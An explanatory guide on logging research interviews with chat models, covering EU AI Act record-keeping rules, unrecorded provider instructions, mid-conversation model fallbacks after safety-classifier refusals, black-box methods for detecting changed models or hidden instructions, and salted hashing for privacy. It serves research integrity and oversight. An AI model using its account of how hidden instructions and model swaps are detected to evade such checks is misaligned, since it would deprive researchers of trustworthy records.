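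Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These rules were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 December 2027 at the latest for most of them and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so providers should check the text in force.

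None of these rules would normally bind a research interview with a chat model, because asking a model about its retirement is neither a clinical trial nor a high-risk use under the AI Act. The clinical rules could apply if the interview were part of a trial, for example of a therapy chatbot that needs FDA approval. Otherwise, the reason to keep such a log is to give other researchers more grounds to believe the results. The clinical rules are the better guide for an interviewer, because the AI Act's logging duty is mainly meant to help people detect risks and monitor a system in use, and it doesn't generally require a full transcript.

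### What the provider may not reveal

The log in the example covers everything the researcher sent, but the provider may have added its own instructions or stored memories before the text reached the model, or replaced the model with an updated one. Such unrecorded changes are the most serious gap in an interviewer's log, and the researcher can only partly fill it.

The simplest precaution is to use the developer interface instead of a consumer chat product, request a dated model version and switch off memory. The researcher should then compare the requested model with the one named in each response. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the two because a request for a general name such as "gpt-4" may be answered by a dated version. The provider supplies the name in the response, so that name is only as reliable as the provider's reporting.

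The model can change partway through a conversation. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes an option that lets another Claude model answer when a Claude 5 model's safety classifiers decline a request. Later turns may then go straight to the second model, so the answers at turns 4 and 12 could come from different models, which would ruin the comparison. Inspect records the names of both models whenever a fallback happens. Refusals can be triggered by a category called "reasoning_extraction", which might conceivably cover questions about a model's inner workings. For an interview, it is safer to leave the option off and log the refusal.

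If the provider reports many more input tokens than the logged messages account for, the model probably received something missing from the log. A normal count is weaker evidence that the log is complete, since a provider might leave its own instructions out of the total.

Researchers can also test the model from outside. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identified the base model behind a chatbot with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. They also tried to detect whether two chatbots had the same hidden instructions. For instructions that were new to it, their method scored 0.768 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.943 with 50 conversations from each chatbot.

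An interviewer could adapt this by asking the same neutral questions in separate conversations before and after the study. A clear difference in the answers would suggest that the model or its instructions had changed. Matching answers would be weaker evidence that nothing had changed, because a change as small as the sentence naming Anthropic's welfare team can be hard to detect and still matter.

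Running an open-weight model on the researcher's own computer removes the problem, because the researcher controls the entire context and the weights don't change. This doesn't help someone studying a particular commercial model.

### Keeping transcripts private

A full log can expose sensitive information, such as a user's name or health problems in the old transcript at turn 9, or a password in a system prompt. The vCon draft forbids recording secrets such as passwords. It recommends storing a hash of the prompt instead of its text when the prompt contains personal data and the file may be shared.

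Hashing protects short messages poorly. If a participant's answer was either "Yes" or "No", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the string stays private.

The same technique lets a researcher delete someone's data on request and still keep a permanent log. The researcher keeps each message and its random string in a restricted store, and puts only the resulting hash in the chain. If a person asks for deletion, the researcher erases the message and the string. The chain still verifies, because it never contained the text. Nobody can then replay the conversation from that point, so the researcher should first run any replays the study depends on.
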